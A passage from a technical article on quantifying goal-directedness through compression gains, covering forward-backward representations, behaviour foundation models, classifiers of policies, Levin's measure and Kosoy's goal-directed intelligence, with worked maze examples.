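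But a different reward usually calls for a different policy, which has a different list. Successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, deal with this for rewards that are weighted sums of d features of the states. A network takes the weights as input and learns the discounted feature totals for the policy that suits them. After training, the observer can enter any weights and read off the policy. The drawback is that the user must choose the features, and needs one per cell to cover every goal of the form "reach this cell".

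Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, let the computer learn the features as well. Their forward-backward representation consists of two networks. The backward network B turns each state into a vector of d numbers that describes how to reach it. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a vector z, and returns d numbers that describe where the agent will go. Training adjusts them so that

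F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ≈ discounted visits to s′ / frequency of s′ in the training data

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The visits are those of an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows the policy π_z, which always picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

Once a reward r is known, the observer reduces it to a vector by averaging over states from the training data:

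z = average of r(s′) × B(s′)

π_z is then the policy for r. To see why, multiply the discounted visits to each state by its reward and add them up. The frequencies cancel, and the result is F(s, a, z) · z, so this expression is the true value of action a for an agent that follows π_z afterwards. By definition, π_z also picks the action for which it is highest. The policy therefore already takes the best action in every state by its own values, and a policy with that property is optimal.

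For the goal "reach the exit", z is B(exit). To add cells that the robot should avoid, the observer subtracts a multiple of their vectors from z. F · z estimates the value of each action, and the observer can turn these values into a probability for each move with the rule exp(beta × value). Unlike soft value iteration, this method needs no new plan when beta changes, but it assumes that the robot doesn't take its own later mistakes into account.

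### What the preparation takes

Training needs recorded moves but no rewards. At each step the computer draws a random vector z and some recorded moves. It then adjusts F and B so that the predicted visits from a state equal the present visit plus γ times the predicted visits from the next state. It repeats this for many values of z, so one network learns a range of policies. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) reports a training time of about an hour on one RTX 4090 graphics card. In *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026), a million training steps took about 14 hours on an older card. Touati and Ollivier point out that the method depends on good exploration, since the networks can't learn about places the data don't cover.

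After that, the work per reward no longer depends on the number of states. With 10,000 sampled states and vectors of 100 numbers, computing z takes a million multiplications, or about a millisecond on a processor that does a billion a second. Scoring 50 moves takes longer because the observer has to run F for each of the four actions at each move, or 200 times in all. The forward network described in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) has more than three million weights, so the 200 runs take over 600 million multiplications, or about 0.6 seconds on the same processor and much less on a graphics card. Exact planning is faster for the 10 by 10 maze. In the maze with 40 doors, where one sweep of value iteration takes five days, the forward-backward method has a large advantage if the networks have learned the maze well enough.

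How well they can learn it depends partly on d. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation of all rewards needs at least S × A numbers per vector. That is 400 for the small maze and 4 × 10¹⁴ with 40 doors, so in a large environment the vector must lose information about some rewards.

The observer can reduce d by deciding beforehand what the rewards may depend on. Touati and Ollivier prove that B can be trained on part of the state with the same guarantees, while F still receives the whole state. In a version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man, they trained B on only the player's position. If the rewards in the maze depend only on the robot's cell, vectors of 100 numbers are enough however many doors there are. The observer can then test the goal "reach the exit" but not "open all the doors".

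Touati and Ollivier also give a bound for imperfect training. If the error in F · B is at most ε on average for every starting state and action, the resulting policy earns at most

3 × ε × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)

less than the best one. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, an error of 0.01 could reduce the total by 3, out of a possible 100.

### Searching for a vector instead of a reward

Fast tests don't make it possible to try 2¹⁰⁰ rewards. But every reward now corresponds to a vector of perhaps 100 numbers, and the observer can adjust those numbers directly to fit the behaviour. Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, do this with a pre-trained forward-backward model. One of their methods, BCFB, uses gradient descent to find the z that minimises

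−average of Σ ln π_z(action)

over the recorded episodes. This is exactly the length of the corrections in a goal-based code, in nats. The networks stay fixed, so the computer never trains a policy for an intermediate reward. A simpler method, ERFB, gives a reward to every state that the system visited, which makes z the average of B over those states. BCFB starts its search from this vector.

Pirotta and colleagues tested both on 21 tasks with mazes and simulated walking robots. For each task they trained an expert on a known reward, then gave each method a single recording of it. The score is the percentage of the expert's total reward that the resulting policy earned:

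| Method | Time per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ERFB | under 5 seconds | 68.8 |
| BCFB | 1 minute | 68.2 |
| BBELLFB, which matches predicted future states | 4 minutes | 59.1 |
| Copying the moves directly | 3 hours 14 minutes | 30.9 |
| TD3-IL, which trains a policy on a reward built from the recording | 7 hours 3 minutes | 70.0 |
| DemoDICE, which matches visited states | 12 hours 59 minutes | 11.9 |

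The times for the first three methods exclude pre-training. If pre-training takes 14 hours, the forward-backward model makes up that time after about two tasks compared with TD3-IL, though the figures come from different machines. DemoDICE did much better when Pirotta and colleagues added expert moves to the general training data, so its low score partly reflects the data they chose.

For goal attribution, the most useful comparison is between BCFB and direct copying. Both look for the policy that makes the recorded moves most probable, but only BCFB restricts the search to policies that are approximately optimal for some reward. This restriction more than doubled the score. In these tasks, then, assuming that the system pursues a reward helped to predict what it would do in states outside the recording. However, Pirotta and colleagues tested only systems that had a reward.

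GOALFB had the highest score, 76.6. At each step, it uses the state ten steps ahead in the recording as the goal. It can follow behaviour that no single reward explains, such as a sequence of ten yoga poses held for 100 steps each. But it doesn't compress the behaviour, because the list of goals is as long as the recording.

Even a single z can be a long description. A hundred numbers at 8 bits each take 800 bits, while naming the exit takes 6.6. If the observer starts from a written rule such as "reach the exit", Alice can send the rule and Bob can compute z from it. But a z found by gradient descent has no such rule, so she has to send the numbers. Knowing z saves at most 2 bits per move, so offsetting those 800 bits would take at least 400 moves.

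On the other hand, this method's planner can't have adapted to the behaviour under test, provided the training data don't include it. A forward-backward model learns from general exploration before anyone gives it the robot's moves, unlike the learners that started from the expert's states. If it misses an exit, the cause is poor exploration or training, and the observer can look for such gaps by testing the model on known rewards.

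### Behaviour foundation models

Researchers call a model of this kind a behaviour foundation model when it is trained once on broad data and can then carry out many tasks in its environment. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a simulated human body. Its model, Meta Motivo, learned partly from motion-capture recordings, which show how people move but not the forces that produce the movement. A user can give it a motion to follow, a pose to reach or a reward to maximise. In the paper's tests, it performed competitively with methods trained for each task and better than the other unsupervised methods tested. The motion-capture data also make an observer's predictions favour human-like ways of pursuing a reward, which suits a human subject better than a robot that moves in unusual ways.

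Other work has improved the representation. In the original method, z is a linear function of the reward, which makes it hard to distinguish rewards that differ only in fine spatial detail. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) removes this linearity. In some of its tests, the new model matched agents trained on a single task with full access to the rewards.

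Zheng and colleagues address a circularity in training. F describes the visits of π_z, but π_z is defined by F, so each changes whenever the other does. They show that the usual proof of convergence doesn't apply, and that the method can fail to converge even in simple examples. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns the visits of a single fixed policy, which is the one that produced the training data. For any reward, it then picks the action that would be best if the agent followed that policy afterwards. On ten simulated control domains, one-step FB performed 24 per cent better on average than the original method.

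One-step FB is more reliable to train, but it doesn't plan fully. Suppose the fixed policy moves at random through a maze where the robot never slips. A cell's value for "reach the exit" depends on how soon a randomly moving robot would get there. Some neighbouring cell always has a higher value, so a robot that keeps moving to the best neighbour reaches the exit. But it may take a wide detour if a randomly moving robot would easily miss the entrance to the shortest route. An observer who used these predictions to describe a robot on the shortest route would have to add corrections that an exact planner's predictions wouldn't need.

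Each of these models is specific to one environment. When a wall moves, the visits change, and F is wrong until someone retrains it. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* adds a network that encodes how the current environment behaves, and the hour of training includes training this network. Such an encoder might also help when the robot has mistaken beliefs. An observer could give the model the wrong map that the robot may have in mind and get a prediction without retraining, as long as that map resembles the environments in the training data.

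### Classifying policies without naming a reward

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, by Xu and Rivera, removes the candidate rewards from the test altogether. The observer generates many artificial policies, some of which optimise a reward and some of which don't, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. There are three ways to generate a policy:

- Uniform policy sampling picks a random action for each state.
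- Uniform reward sampling gives every state or transition a random reward between −1 and 1, then solves for an optimal or nearly optimal policy.
- Uniform sparsity sampling gives random rewards to only some of the transitions and almost none to the others, then solves in the same way.

Sparse rewards stand in for simple ones, because a reward with only a few non-zero entries takes less space to write down. The goal-directedness of a policy π is a ratio, for example

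G(π) = P(π given random rewards) / P(π given random policies)

Calculating the top line directly would require going through all the rewards for which π is optimal. Instead, the observer trains the classifier on equal numbers of both kinds of policy. If the classifier gives probability c that π came from a random reward, then by Bayes' rule G = c / (1 − c). For example, a policy with c = 0.9 has G = 9.

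The logarithm of G is a compression gain: a code based on random rewards takes log₂ G fewer bits than a lookup table. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies, so the lookup table takes 20 bits. When G is 9, the code based on random rewards takes 3.2 bits fewer. Like Orseau and colleagues' mixture of agents, this code averages over the rewards instead of choosing the best one, so the classifier never has to identify a specific reward.

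Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 deterministic MDPs of this size, with γ = 0.9. In every state, at least one action left the system where it was. They solved for the optimal policy in half of the MDPs and chose a random policy in the other half, then trained classifiers on hand-made features of the policies. The most useful feature was whether the policy stays in a state forever, which they call a self-loop. The next most useful were the number of states directly reachable from those the policy passes through, and then the number of moves before it starts repeating itself. The optimal policies had fewer self-loops and kept more states within reach. This makes sense because a random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average, while an optimal policy does so only where staying gives the highest return.

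Combining the features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and a neural network did no better than logistic regression. The features also failed to separate policies made for sparse rewards from those made for dense ones.

The result also depends on the environment, because random rewards favour recognisable policies only when the environment is structured. When Xu and Rivera used entirely random transition probabilities and solved for 10,000 random rewards, no policy was optimal more than three times. The optimal policies were spread almost as evenly as policies chosen at random, so knowing that a system pursues some random reward would save hardly any bits.

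Xu and Rivera also tried a larger environment, a simulated taxi with 500 states and 6 actions. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones. A set of 40 graph neural networks learned to distinguish the two groups well, but it was less clear what the networks had learned. In one check, the researchers changed 70 to 80 actions in policies trained for the taxi's normal task, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The altered policies should have looked less goal-directed, but their ratings stayed about the same. Xu and Rivera regard this as evidence against their classifiers and call the tests inconclusive.

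### Sparse and dense training in a language model

A language model has no table of states from which to compute optimal policies, so Xu and Rivera used training losses in place of rewards. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. They trained the dense version on its errors on every token (a word or part of a word), and the sparse version on its errors on one or ten randomly chosen tokens in each text. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the versions by their internal activations.

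To test whether the classifier generalised beyond one data set, the researchers tried it on models fine-tuned on other mathematics problems. It ranked the models in the expected order, with one-token training the most sparse, ten-token training in between and full training the most dense. Accuracy for the dense loss was above 70 per cent. In another test, it labelled a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which gives feedback on whole answers, as sparse about 66 per cent of the time.

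But the sparse and dense models had the same task, predicting the next token of a worked solution. They differed in how much feedback they received, so the classifier detected an effect of the training method. Interpreting this as goal-directedness requires assuming that sparse feedback produces more goal-directed models, which the experiment didn't test. Xu and Rivera warn that the classifier may have picked up features of their fine-tuning process.

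Even a perfect classifier of this kind would only estimate whether a system resembles those made by optimising randomly drawn rewards, which is easier than identifying the reward the system pursues. Two robots that head for opposite corners of the maze could get the same high rating, and that rating would not help predict where either robot goes if a wall moves. A system with an unusual goal might also get a low rating because the random rewards included nothing like it.

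The observer does all the planning beforehand, on artificial examples. The taxi experiments took about three hours on a laptop, and the language model tests needed a single A100 graphics card. Once the planning is done, rating a new system requires only its features and one run of the classifier, with no search over rewards. An observer with many systems to examine could use the ratings to decide which ones to search for a particular goal.

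## Counting computation as part of the description

Training a forward-backward model may take 14 hours, but that time doesn't add to the length of the descriptions an observer gets from it. With exact planning, too, naming the exit cell takes 6.6 bits whether Bob needs a millisecond or 15,000 years to work out the robot's moves. Some people object that a description isn't really short if it takes a very long time to decode, and would include the computation needed to decode it in the score.

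### Three sizes for one chess player

In *Goals and short descriptions* (2020), Michele Campolo argues that a reward of low complexity is a sign of goal-directed behaviour, especially in large environments. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program, with no limit on how long it runs. A commenter asked what this implies for a chess player like AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. Suppose the code that trains the player takes 50,000 bytes, the trained network a billion, and the test for checkmate 100. Which of these numbers is the player's complexity?

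The commenter guessed that Campolo would say 50,000, because one program could train a network for a year and then run it. Another of Campolo's examples, minimax search, suggests a smaller number. It goes through every possible continuation of the game and picks the winning moves. The program needs little more than the test for checkmate, and it also works on a larger board. The commenter, however, had been thinking of the algorithm that runs while the player chooses a move. Search algorithms tend to be simpler than networks but slower to run.

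To compare the three, suppose that the search routine takes 900 bytes in addition to the test, that there are 10¹²⁰ possible games (Claude Shannon's estimate), and that training runs for a year at a billion operations a second. The network needs about two billion operations per move.

| Description | Length in bits | Operations before the first move | Length + log₂ time | Length + 1 bit per billion operations |
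|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 8,000 | 10¹²⁰ | 8,399 | 10¹¹¹ |
| Training program | 400,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 400,055 | 32 million |
| Finished network | 8 billion | 2 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion |

The search is the shortest description when only length counts. Adding the logarithm of the running time doesn't change the order, but adding a penalty for each operation puts the training program first and the search last. The search plays perfectly and the network doesn't, so their moves differ slightly, and an observer who used the search to describe the network's play would have to add corrections.

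### Levin's measure and the speed prior

Leonid Levin introduced the version with a logarithm in the 1970s:

Kt(x) = minimum over programs p that print x of [ length of p + log₂(running time of p) ]

Each doubling of a program's running time counts as one more bit of description. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) applies a similar idea to probabilities. It gives a program a weight of roughly 2^(−length) divided by its running time, so doubling the running time halves the weight.

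Because running time is counted by its logarithm, searching for information adds as many bits as storing it. A program that needs a 20-bit password can contain the password, which adds 20 bits of length, or try all 2²⁰ possibilities, which adds 20 bits for running time.

For the maze robot, planning takes a million operations, which adds 20 bits and lengthens the goal-based code from 38 bits to 58. Uniform guessing takes 50 lookups, which add about 6 bits, for a total of 106. The compression gain therefore falls from 62 bits to 48. In the maze with doors, each new door doubles the number of states and so adds one bit. With 40 doors, a single sweep of value iteration adds 49 bits, and the gain is 19 bits. With 60 doors, it adds 69 bits, which makes the goal-based code one bit longer than the code for uniform guessing.

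More data can reverse this result, because Bob only has to plan once. After 500 moves with the same rate of strays, the goal-based code takes 389 bits and guessing takes 1,009. The observer would again conclude that the robot wants to reach the exit, although Bob would still need 15,000 years to recover the moves. Anyone who thinks that a plan that takes this long to compute explains nothing needs a larger penalty for computation than Levin's. At one bit per billion operations, the sweep would add 460 billion bits, but it's hard to justify choosing a billion.

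The number of bits added for computation also depends on the planner. If the doors are irrelevant to the route, a planner that ignores them brings the number back to about 20. Levin's measure takes the minimum over all programs, so an observer who knows only a slow planner will overestimate its value.

### When only devices have a charge for time

Orseau and colleagues considered the speed prior for their devices, the descriptions that mention no goal. Without a penalty for running time, a device program can contain a planner and a reward, so the agent description can be shorter than the best device description by at most the length of the planner. If the planner takes 1,000 bits, the difference can't exceed 1,000 bits, however goal-directed the system is. The speed prior loosens this limit because it also penalizes a device that contains a planner for the planner's running time.

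Their agent descriptions, however, have no such charge. The observer can use the Bellman equation, which underlies value iteration, for free. Orseau and colleagues point out that everything may then look like an agent, if an observer can rewrite any device as one. Take a device program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps, and suppose that c extra bits turn it into a reward for doing whatever the device does. The two lengths are

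- as a device: ℓ + log₂ t
- as an agent: ℓ + c

The agent description is shorter whenever log₂ t exceeds c. If c is 20, any program that runs for more than about a million steps looks like an agent, even if it has no goal.

Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a reward the weight 2^(−2 × length) instead of 2^(−length), which doubles its contribution to the score. The rewritten device then takes 2ℓ + 2c bits. For a device of 1,000 bits, the rewritten version is shorter than the device description only if the program runs for more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, so the change deals with this problem.

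Doubling the reward's description length on the agent side also penalises real goals with long descriptions. Suppose the planner takes 1,000 bits and a plan takes a million operations, which add about 20 bits at Levin's rate. A reward of length L then takes 2L bits on the agent side, while a device containing the planner and the same reward takes L + 1,020. The observer will therefore classify any system with a goal longer than 1,020 bits as a device. A reward network with 4,000 weights at 8 bits each takes 32,000 bits, so it would fail this test even if it described the system's goal exactly. The doubling also doesn't account for the computation used in planning. With 60 doors, it adds 6.6 bits for "reach the exit", though one sweep would add 69 bits at Levin's rate. Orseau and colleagues offer the doubling only as an example, and their experiments don't test it because they use equal weights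 for the four balloons.

A more direct fix would be to count the planning time in both descriptions. The agent description would then take L + log₂ t bits, and the description of the device with a planner inside would take L + 1,000 + log₂ t bits. This is fair, but the largest possible gain is again the length of the planner. To get a larger gain, the observer would have to exclude devices that contain planners, and it's not obvious how to recognise them.

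### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy compares the complexity of a policy with that of the reward it pursues, and measures both in the same way, so she avoids separate codes for agents and devices.

Kosoy starts from the idea that a system is goal-directed if its policy is optimal for some reward and some belief about the environment. Every policy meets this condition for some contrived reward or belief, so the next step is to require that the reward and belief be much simpler than the policy. She thought at first that no policy could meet this requirement if simplicity were measured by description length alone. "The optimal policy for this reward and this belief" is itself a description of the policy, only a constant number of bits longer than the reward and belief together. She therefore added computation to the measure, because finding the best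 policy can take far more work than evaluating the reward.

In her measure, a program first produces a circuit, and the circuit then chooses the actions. For a trained system, the program corresponds to training and the circuit to the finished network. She counts five resources:

| Resource | How Kosoy measures it | For the chess player |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Length of the program | 50,000 bytes of training code |
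| Precomputation time | Running time of the program | A year of self-play |
| Precomputation memory | Memory the program needs | At least the billion bytes of weights |
| Computation time | Size of the circuit | Operations per move |
| Computation memory | Depth of the circuit or the bits it remembers between moves, whichever is larger | Mainly the layers of the network |

The complexity C is a weighted sum of the five quantities, with Kosoy taking logarithms of the two times for the reason given in the password example. She suggests setting the weight of description to 1. The answer to the commenter's question then depends on the other weights. If memory has zero weight, the chess player's complexity is not much more than the 400,000 bits of its training code. If a bit of precomputation memory has the same weight as a bit of code, the complexity is at least 8 billion.

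A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a reward r and a belief such that every policy π′ that earns at least as much as π satisfies

C(π′) ≥ D(belief) + C(r) + g

The expected earnings are calculated using the agent's belief. D(belief) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It compares the agent's belief with a broad reference prior that favours environments with a low C. The divergence is infinite if the agent rules out something that the reference prior allows.

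When a goal-based code uses Levin's measure, a slow plan counts against a goal, but in Kosoy's definition a hard planning problem raises g, because every policy that solves it has a high C. The maze robot can't score very high. If the map is given and memory use isn't counted, a 1,000-bit planner can produce a policy as good as the robot's, so g is at most a little over 1,000 bits. The lookup table for the 100 by 100 maze takes 20,000 bits, but this doesn't raise g, because a policy with a lower C does just as well.

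The penalty for beliefs seems too small, though. Suppose a robot follows a random lookup table because it is 99.9 per cent sure that any other move leads to disaster, and it spreads the remaining 0.1 per cent according to the reference prior. Its belief gives every environment at least a thousandth of the reference probability, so D is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however long the table is. Any policy that does as well must copy the table, at least for the moves that still matter after discounting. The robot can then get a high score for following a random table. Kosoy meant the definition to prevent people from hiding a policy in the belief like this.

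### Wrapping a policy as a reward

The same trick fails with rewards. One reader objected that a short wrapper can turn any deterministic policy into a reward much like the one Armstrong and Mindermann construct. Any way of shortening the reward then also shortens the policy, so the reader concluded that a policy could never be much more complex than its reward.

Kosoy replied that this is true only of the wrapped reward, which gives a g of about 0 and so can't make a system look goal-directed. A high g requires some other reward that is much simpler than every policy that does as well. Her answer also removes the imbalance in the agent-or-device test. C(r) includes the computation needed to evaluate the reward, so wrapping a slow device no longer hides its running time.

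The wrapped policy is the baseline in *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, which defines a system's "telos" as

telos = length of the behaviour + length of the wrapper − length of the simplest reward for which the behaviour is optimal

The last term includes the bits needed to pick out this behaviour from all the others that the reward makes optimal, much like the corrections in a goal-based code, so using the zero reward does not shorten the description. A machine that finds ways to make paperclips in all circumstances has an enormous telos, a pocket calculator has almost none, and humans are somewhere in between. This definition does not count computation, and it requires the behaviour to be exactly optimal. If the machine sometimes makes a mistake, "make paperclips" no longer qualifies as its reward. Kosoy's definition tolerates mistakes because it measures the description needed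 to do at least as well.

### A correction and a later version

Kosoy later realised that the definition makes sense without counting computation. Her argument had assumed that one can turn "the optimal policy for this reward and this belief" into a program. This assumption fails if the agent's belief is the Solomonoff prior, a mixture of all computable environments that gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The optimal policy then has a short description, but no program can compute the mixture or act optimally under it, and policies that come closer to the optimum can need longer and longer programs. With plain program length K in place of C, g can therefore be arbitrarily large.

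In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, Kosoy develops this version into the algorithmic descriptive agency measure (ADAM):

g(π) = maximum over r and M of [ K(simplest policy that does at least as well as π) − K(r, M) ]

M is a universal machine, in effect a programming language, and the agent considers environments with shorter programs in that language more likely. K(r, M) is the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the machine together. Including the machine also seems to solve the problem with beliefs, because a machine that makes disaster likely whenever the robot departs from its table would have to contain the table, and K(r, M) would then include the table's length.

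Kosoy hopes that such a measure can also identify which reward a system pursues, contrary to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that this can't be determined from behaviour alone. She expects the inferred reward to be stable for strongly goal-directed systems but not for a rock. She conjectured that two rewards with the same ideal agent must be equivalent in a certain local sense, but a reader found a counterexample. If two rewards differ only after an action that the agent never chooses, the same policy can be ideal for both, so the agent's behaviour doesn't show which reward it has.

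Another reader of the 2023 agenda argued that ADAM may give low scores to very capable agents. A short program can approximate the ideal agent by computing for n steps, and a fast-growing function can express an enormous n in a few symbols. The resulting policy pursues its reward extremely well, but its short description limits its score. Kosoy agreed. She regards the version without computation as a toy model and would count computation in a realistic one, using a measure such as C.

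How much this helps depends on how many bits each doubling of running time adds to the total. The reader's program would run for so long that even the logarithm of its running time is enormous. In chess, though, exhaustive search plays at least as well as the trained network, and its total by Levin's measure is only 8,399 bits. If each doubling adds one bit and memory isn't counted, the network's g can't be much more than 8,000 bits, although its training code alone takes 400,000. The search's total would exceed that of training only if each doubling added at least several hundred bits.

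### What the observer has to compute

Unlike the length of the shortest program, Levin's measure can be computed, by an algorithm that runs programs in rounds. In round k, it runs every program of ℓ bits for 2^(k − ℓ) steps. A program whose length plus log-time is k finishes in that round, and any program with a smaller sum would have finished earlier. If no program is the beginning of another, the rounds up to k take at most about 2^(k + 1) steps in total.

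This is closely related to the time needed to test goals in the maze. Naming one cell takes 6.6 bits and planning for it adds 20 bits, for a total of 26.6. The observer needs 2^26.6, or about 100 million, operations to plan for all 100 cells, which takes 0.1 seconds. In general, when the candidates are equally long and take equally long to plan for, a goal's length plus the logarithm of its planning time equals the logarithm of the time needed to test every candidate, because that time is the number of candidates, 2^length, multiplied by the planning time for each.

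Counting computation time as part of the description lets the observer decide when to give up on a plan. Once the observer has a description totaling 58 bits, planning for a 10-bit reward can use at most 2⁴⁸ operations, or about three days, before the total exceeds 58 bits. The observer therefore needn't start a plan that takes 15,000 years. But there are 2¹⁰ rewards of that length, and planning for all of them could still take nine years. The same nine-year limit applies separately to each other length.

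Kosoy is also pessimistic about this approach in the 2023 agenda, writing that limits like the speed prior typically lead to agents that are computable but still intractable. She mentions a connection with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. For example, a robot might choose its moves by running a cipher with a secret 128-bit key. A program of a few thousand bits can reproduce a million moves in seconds, so the description is short and quick to run. But if the cipher is secure, an observer who sees only the moves has no practical way to find the key, so counting the time it takes to run a description doesn't make the description easier to find.

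Kosoy's own measure requires another search. An observer can show that g is low for a particular reward and belief by finding one policy that does as well as the system and has a short description, counting computation, but showing that g is high requires ruling out every policy with a shorter description. If the reward and belief take 20 bits and g is supposed to be 40, there are up to 2⁶⁰ policies to rule out. Checking that many would take 37 years at a billion policies a second, and evaluating even one policy across all the environments that the agent considers possible could take much longer than a billionth of a second. A proof could replace the search, but it would have to show that no short, fast algorithm does as well. Complexity theorists find such proofs very difficult, and P versus NP is a question of this kind.

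Kosoy listed the complexity of evaluating g as an open problem when she proposed the definition, both for an observer who can only query the policy and for one who has its program. Her later questions are mostly about which scores are possible. For example, she asks whether any policies with n internal states score close to the upper bound of about n log n.

One variant does let the observer avoid planning. *PreDCA*, a summary of a talk by Kosoy, gives it as

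g = −log₂(probability that a random policy does at least as well)

and subtracts the length of the reward to get a measure of agency. The observer can estimate this by drawing random policies, running them and counting how many do as well as the system. But it takes about 2^g draws to find one that does, so a thousand draws can measure a g of only about 10 bits. The definition doesn't include running time either. If the observer draws policies by generating random programs, a program of k bits comes up with a probability of about 2^(−k), so this g can't be much higher than the one based on the simplest policy. Kosoy leaves open whether the resulting measures always agree up to a constant.

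In the 2023 agenda, Kosoy tries to reduce the computation by changing how an observer describes the environment. As with the doors, the number of states grows too fast for a practical planner to ignore the environment's structure. Kosoy writes that adding time limits to general programs doesn't work well, perhaps because the limits are unrelated to how the parts of a description fit together. She would prefer a more restricted language that can describe only environments in which planning is feasible. One candidate, compositional polytope-MDPs, combines small MDPs by placing parts that don't interact side by side and by arranging processes in a hierarchy of time scales. The time needed to find the optimal policy is polynomial in the length of the description, however many states the description implies.

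If each of the 60 doors were in a separate room with its own robot and its own reward, an observer could plan for each room separately and ignore the 2⁶⁰ combinations of open and shut doors. In the original maze, the parts interact, because a plate in one corner may open a door on the only route to the exit. Since no planner is fast for every compactly described MDP, any description language in which planning is always fast must exclude some of them.

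## What an approximate score says about the exact one

Where exact planning is too slow, an observer can report only an approximate compression gain. With a learned planner, this score can be higher or lower than the exact one, so a reported saving of 50 bits does not guarantee that the best goal-based code saves at least 50. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score from their search over rewards as a lower bound, but call the bound approximate if the planner's values are also estimates.

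### Three errors

The reported gain differs from the exact one by three terms:

reported gain = exact gain − search error − planning error + uncharged length

The exact gain is the description-length ideal, computed by considering every reward, planning exactly for each, and counting every bit. Search error is the number of bits by which the best reward scores better than the one the observer found, with exact planning for both. Planning error is the number of extra bits of corrections needed for the reward found when the observer's planner is used instead of an exact one. Uncharged length is the length of anything Bob would need to decode the message that the observer didn't count.

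Search error can't be negative, because no reward scores higher than the best one. With exact planning and a full count, the other two terms are zero, so the reported gain is a lower bound on the exact gain, however poor the search is.

Planning error usually lowers the score further but can also raise it. Leaving part of the description length uncounted always raises it. The total alone doesn't show which has happened. A reported 49 bits could come from an exact gain of 74 bits and a poor planner, or from an exact gain of 0 and 49 uncounted bits.

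### Missing the best reward

A search can miss the best reward by a wide margin. Suppose the observer draws rewards at random by tossing a coin for each bit of their description. Each draw has a 2⁻ᵏ chance of producing a particular k-bit reward, so the chance of finding it in N draws is about N × 2⁻ᵏ, as long as this number is small. For a 40-bit reward and a million draws, the chance is about 9 in 10 million. A 50% chance would take about 760 billion draws, or about 24 years if planning for each draw takes a millisecond.

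The observer may still find a reward that does nearly as well. If the exit is at the end of a corridor, the goal of reaching the cell next to it predicts every move but the last. Following a gradient also works far better than drawing at random, but there is no such simple formula for how close it comes. In CliffWorld, the gradient search stopped about 5 bits per episode short of a reward that the network could represent. The observer can repeat the search from new starting weights and keep the highest score. If planning is exact and the count is full, that score is still a lower bound on the exact score.

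The search also misses any goal that the rewards can't express. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG may be misleadingly low if a system pursues a variable that nobody thought to measure. They conclude that a low score shows a lack of evidence for a goal rather than evidence that there is none.

### Mispredicting the moves

Suppose a robot chooses among four moves 40 times. Recording its choices takes 80 bits under uniform guessing. Naming its goal takes 6 bits, and the robot always takes the single best move for that goal. An exact planner predicts every move from the goal, so the record needs no corrections and the goal saves 74 bits.

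Now suppose the observer has a learned planner that picks the best move 90 per cent of the time. If it assigns probabilities as the planner in the first maze example did, with 0.9 for its choice and the rest divided equally, the corrections take about 25 bits and the saving drops to 49. For less accurate planners, with probabilities that match their accuracy, it drops further:

| Moves predicted correctly | Corrections (bits) | Saving (bits) |
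|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 74 |
| 90% | 25 | 49 |
| 70% | 54 | 20 |
| 50% | 72 | 2 |

Overconfidence makes this worse. If the planner that is right 90 per cent of the time gives its choices a probability of 0.99, the corrections take 33 bits and the saving is 41 bits.

Planning errors can also change which goal scores best, because some goals are harder to plan for than others. Suppose the robot's real goal is far away, and the planner predicts only half the robot's moves when given that goal but 60 per cent when given a nearby landmark. If both goals take 6 bits to name, the landmark saves 10 bits and the real goal saves 2. The observer would then choose the landmark, even after testing the real goal.

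Some of these errors don't shrink with more data. One way to train a network for Q on recorded moves is to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r(s, a) + γV(s′). Kang shows that when each recorded move has only one next state, the average of this squared difference is the square of the true error plus γ² times the variance of V(s′). If a robot's move leads to a cell worth 1 half the time and a cell worth 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25, and at γ = 0.99 the extra term is about 0.245. Training can reduce this term by making the two cells' estimated values more alike, even though their true values are 1 and 0. Two independent next states for the same move would remove the bias, but recordings rarely contain them.

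Planning error is negative when the planner's mistakes match the system's own. Suppose the robot takes a wrong turn at 4 of the 40 junctions, and a learned planner makes the same mistakes. The learned planner predicts all 40 moves, while the exact planner gets 4 wrong and needs about 25 bits of corrections, so the approximate score is higher than the exact one. If the learned planner had no access to the robot's moves during training, the difference is a real saving, because Bob can decode the message with a planner he already had. The observer has then found a better description of the robot than "pursues this goal and plans perfectly".

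### Bits left out of the count

The more serious overestimate comes from a planner that has already seen the answers. Suppose a system chooses left or right 100 times, tossing a coin each time. Its moves take 100 bits to describe, and no code fixed in advance is likely to do much better. The chance that a random string has a description at least c bits shorter than itself is less than 2⁻ᶜ, a standard bound given in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). For a saving of 20 bits, that is less than one in a million.

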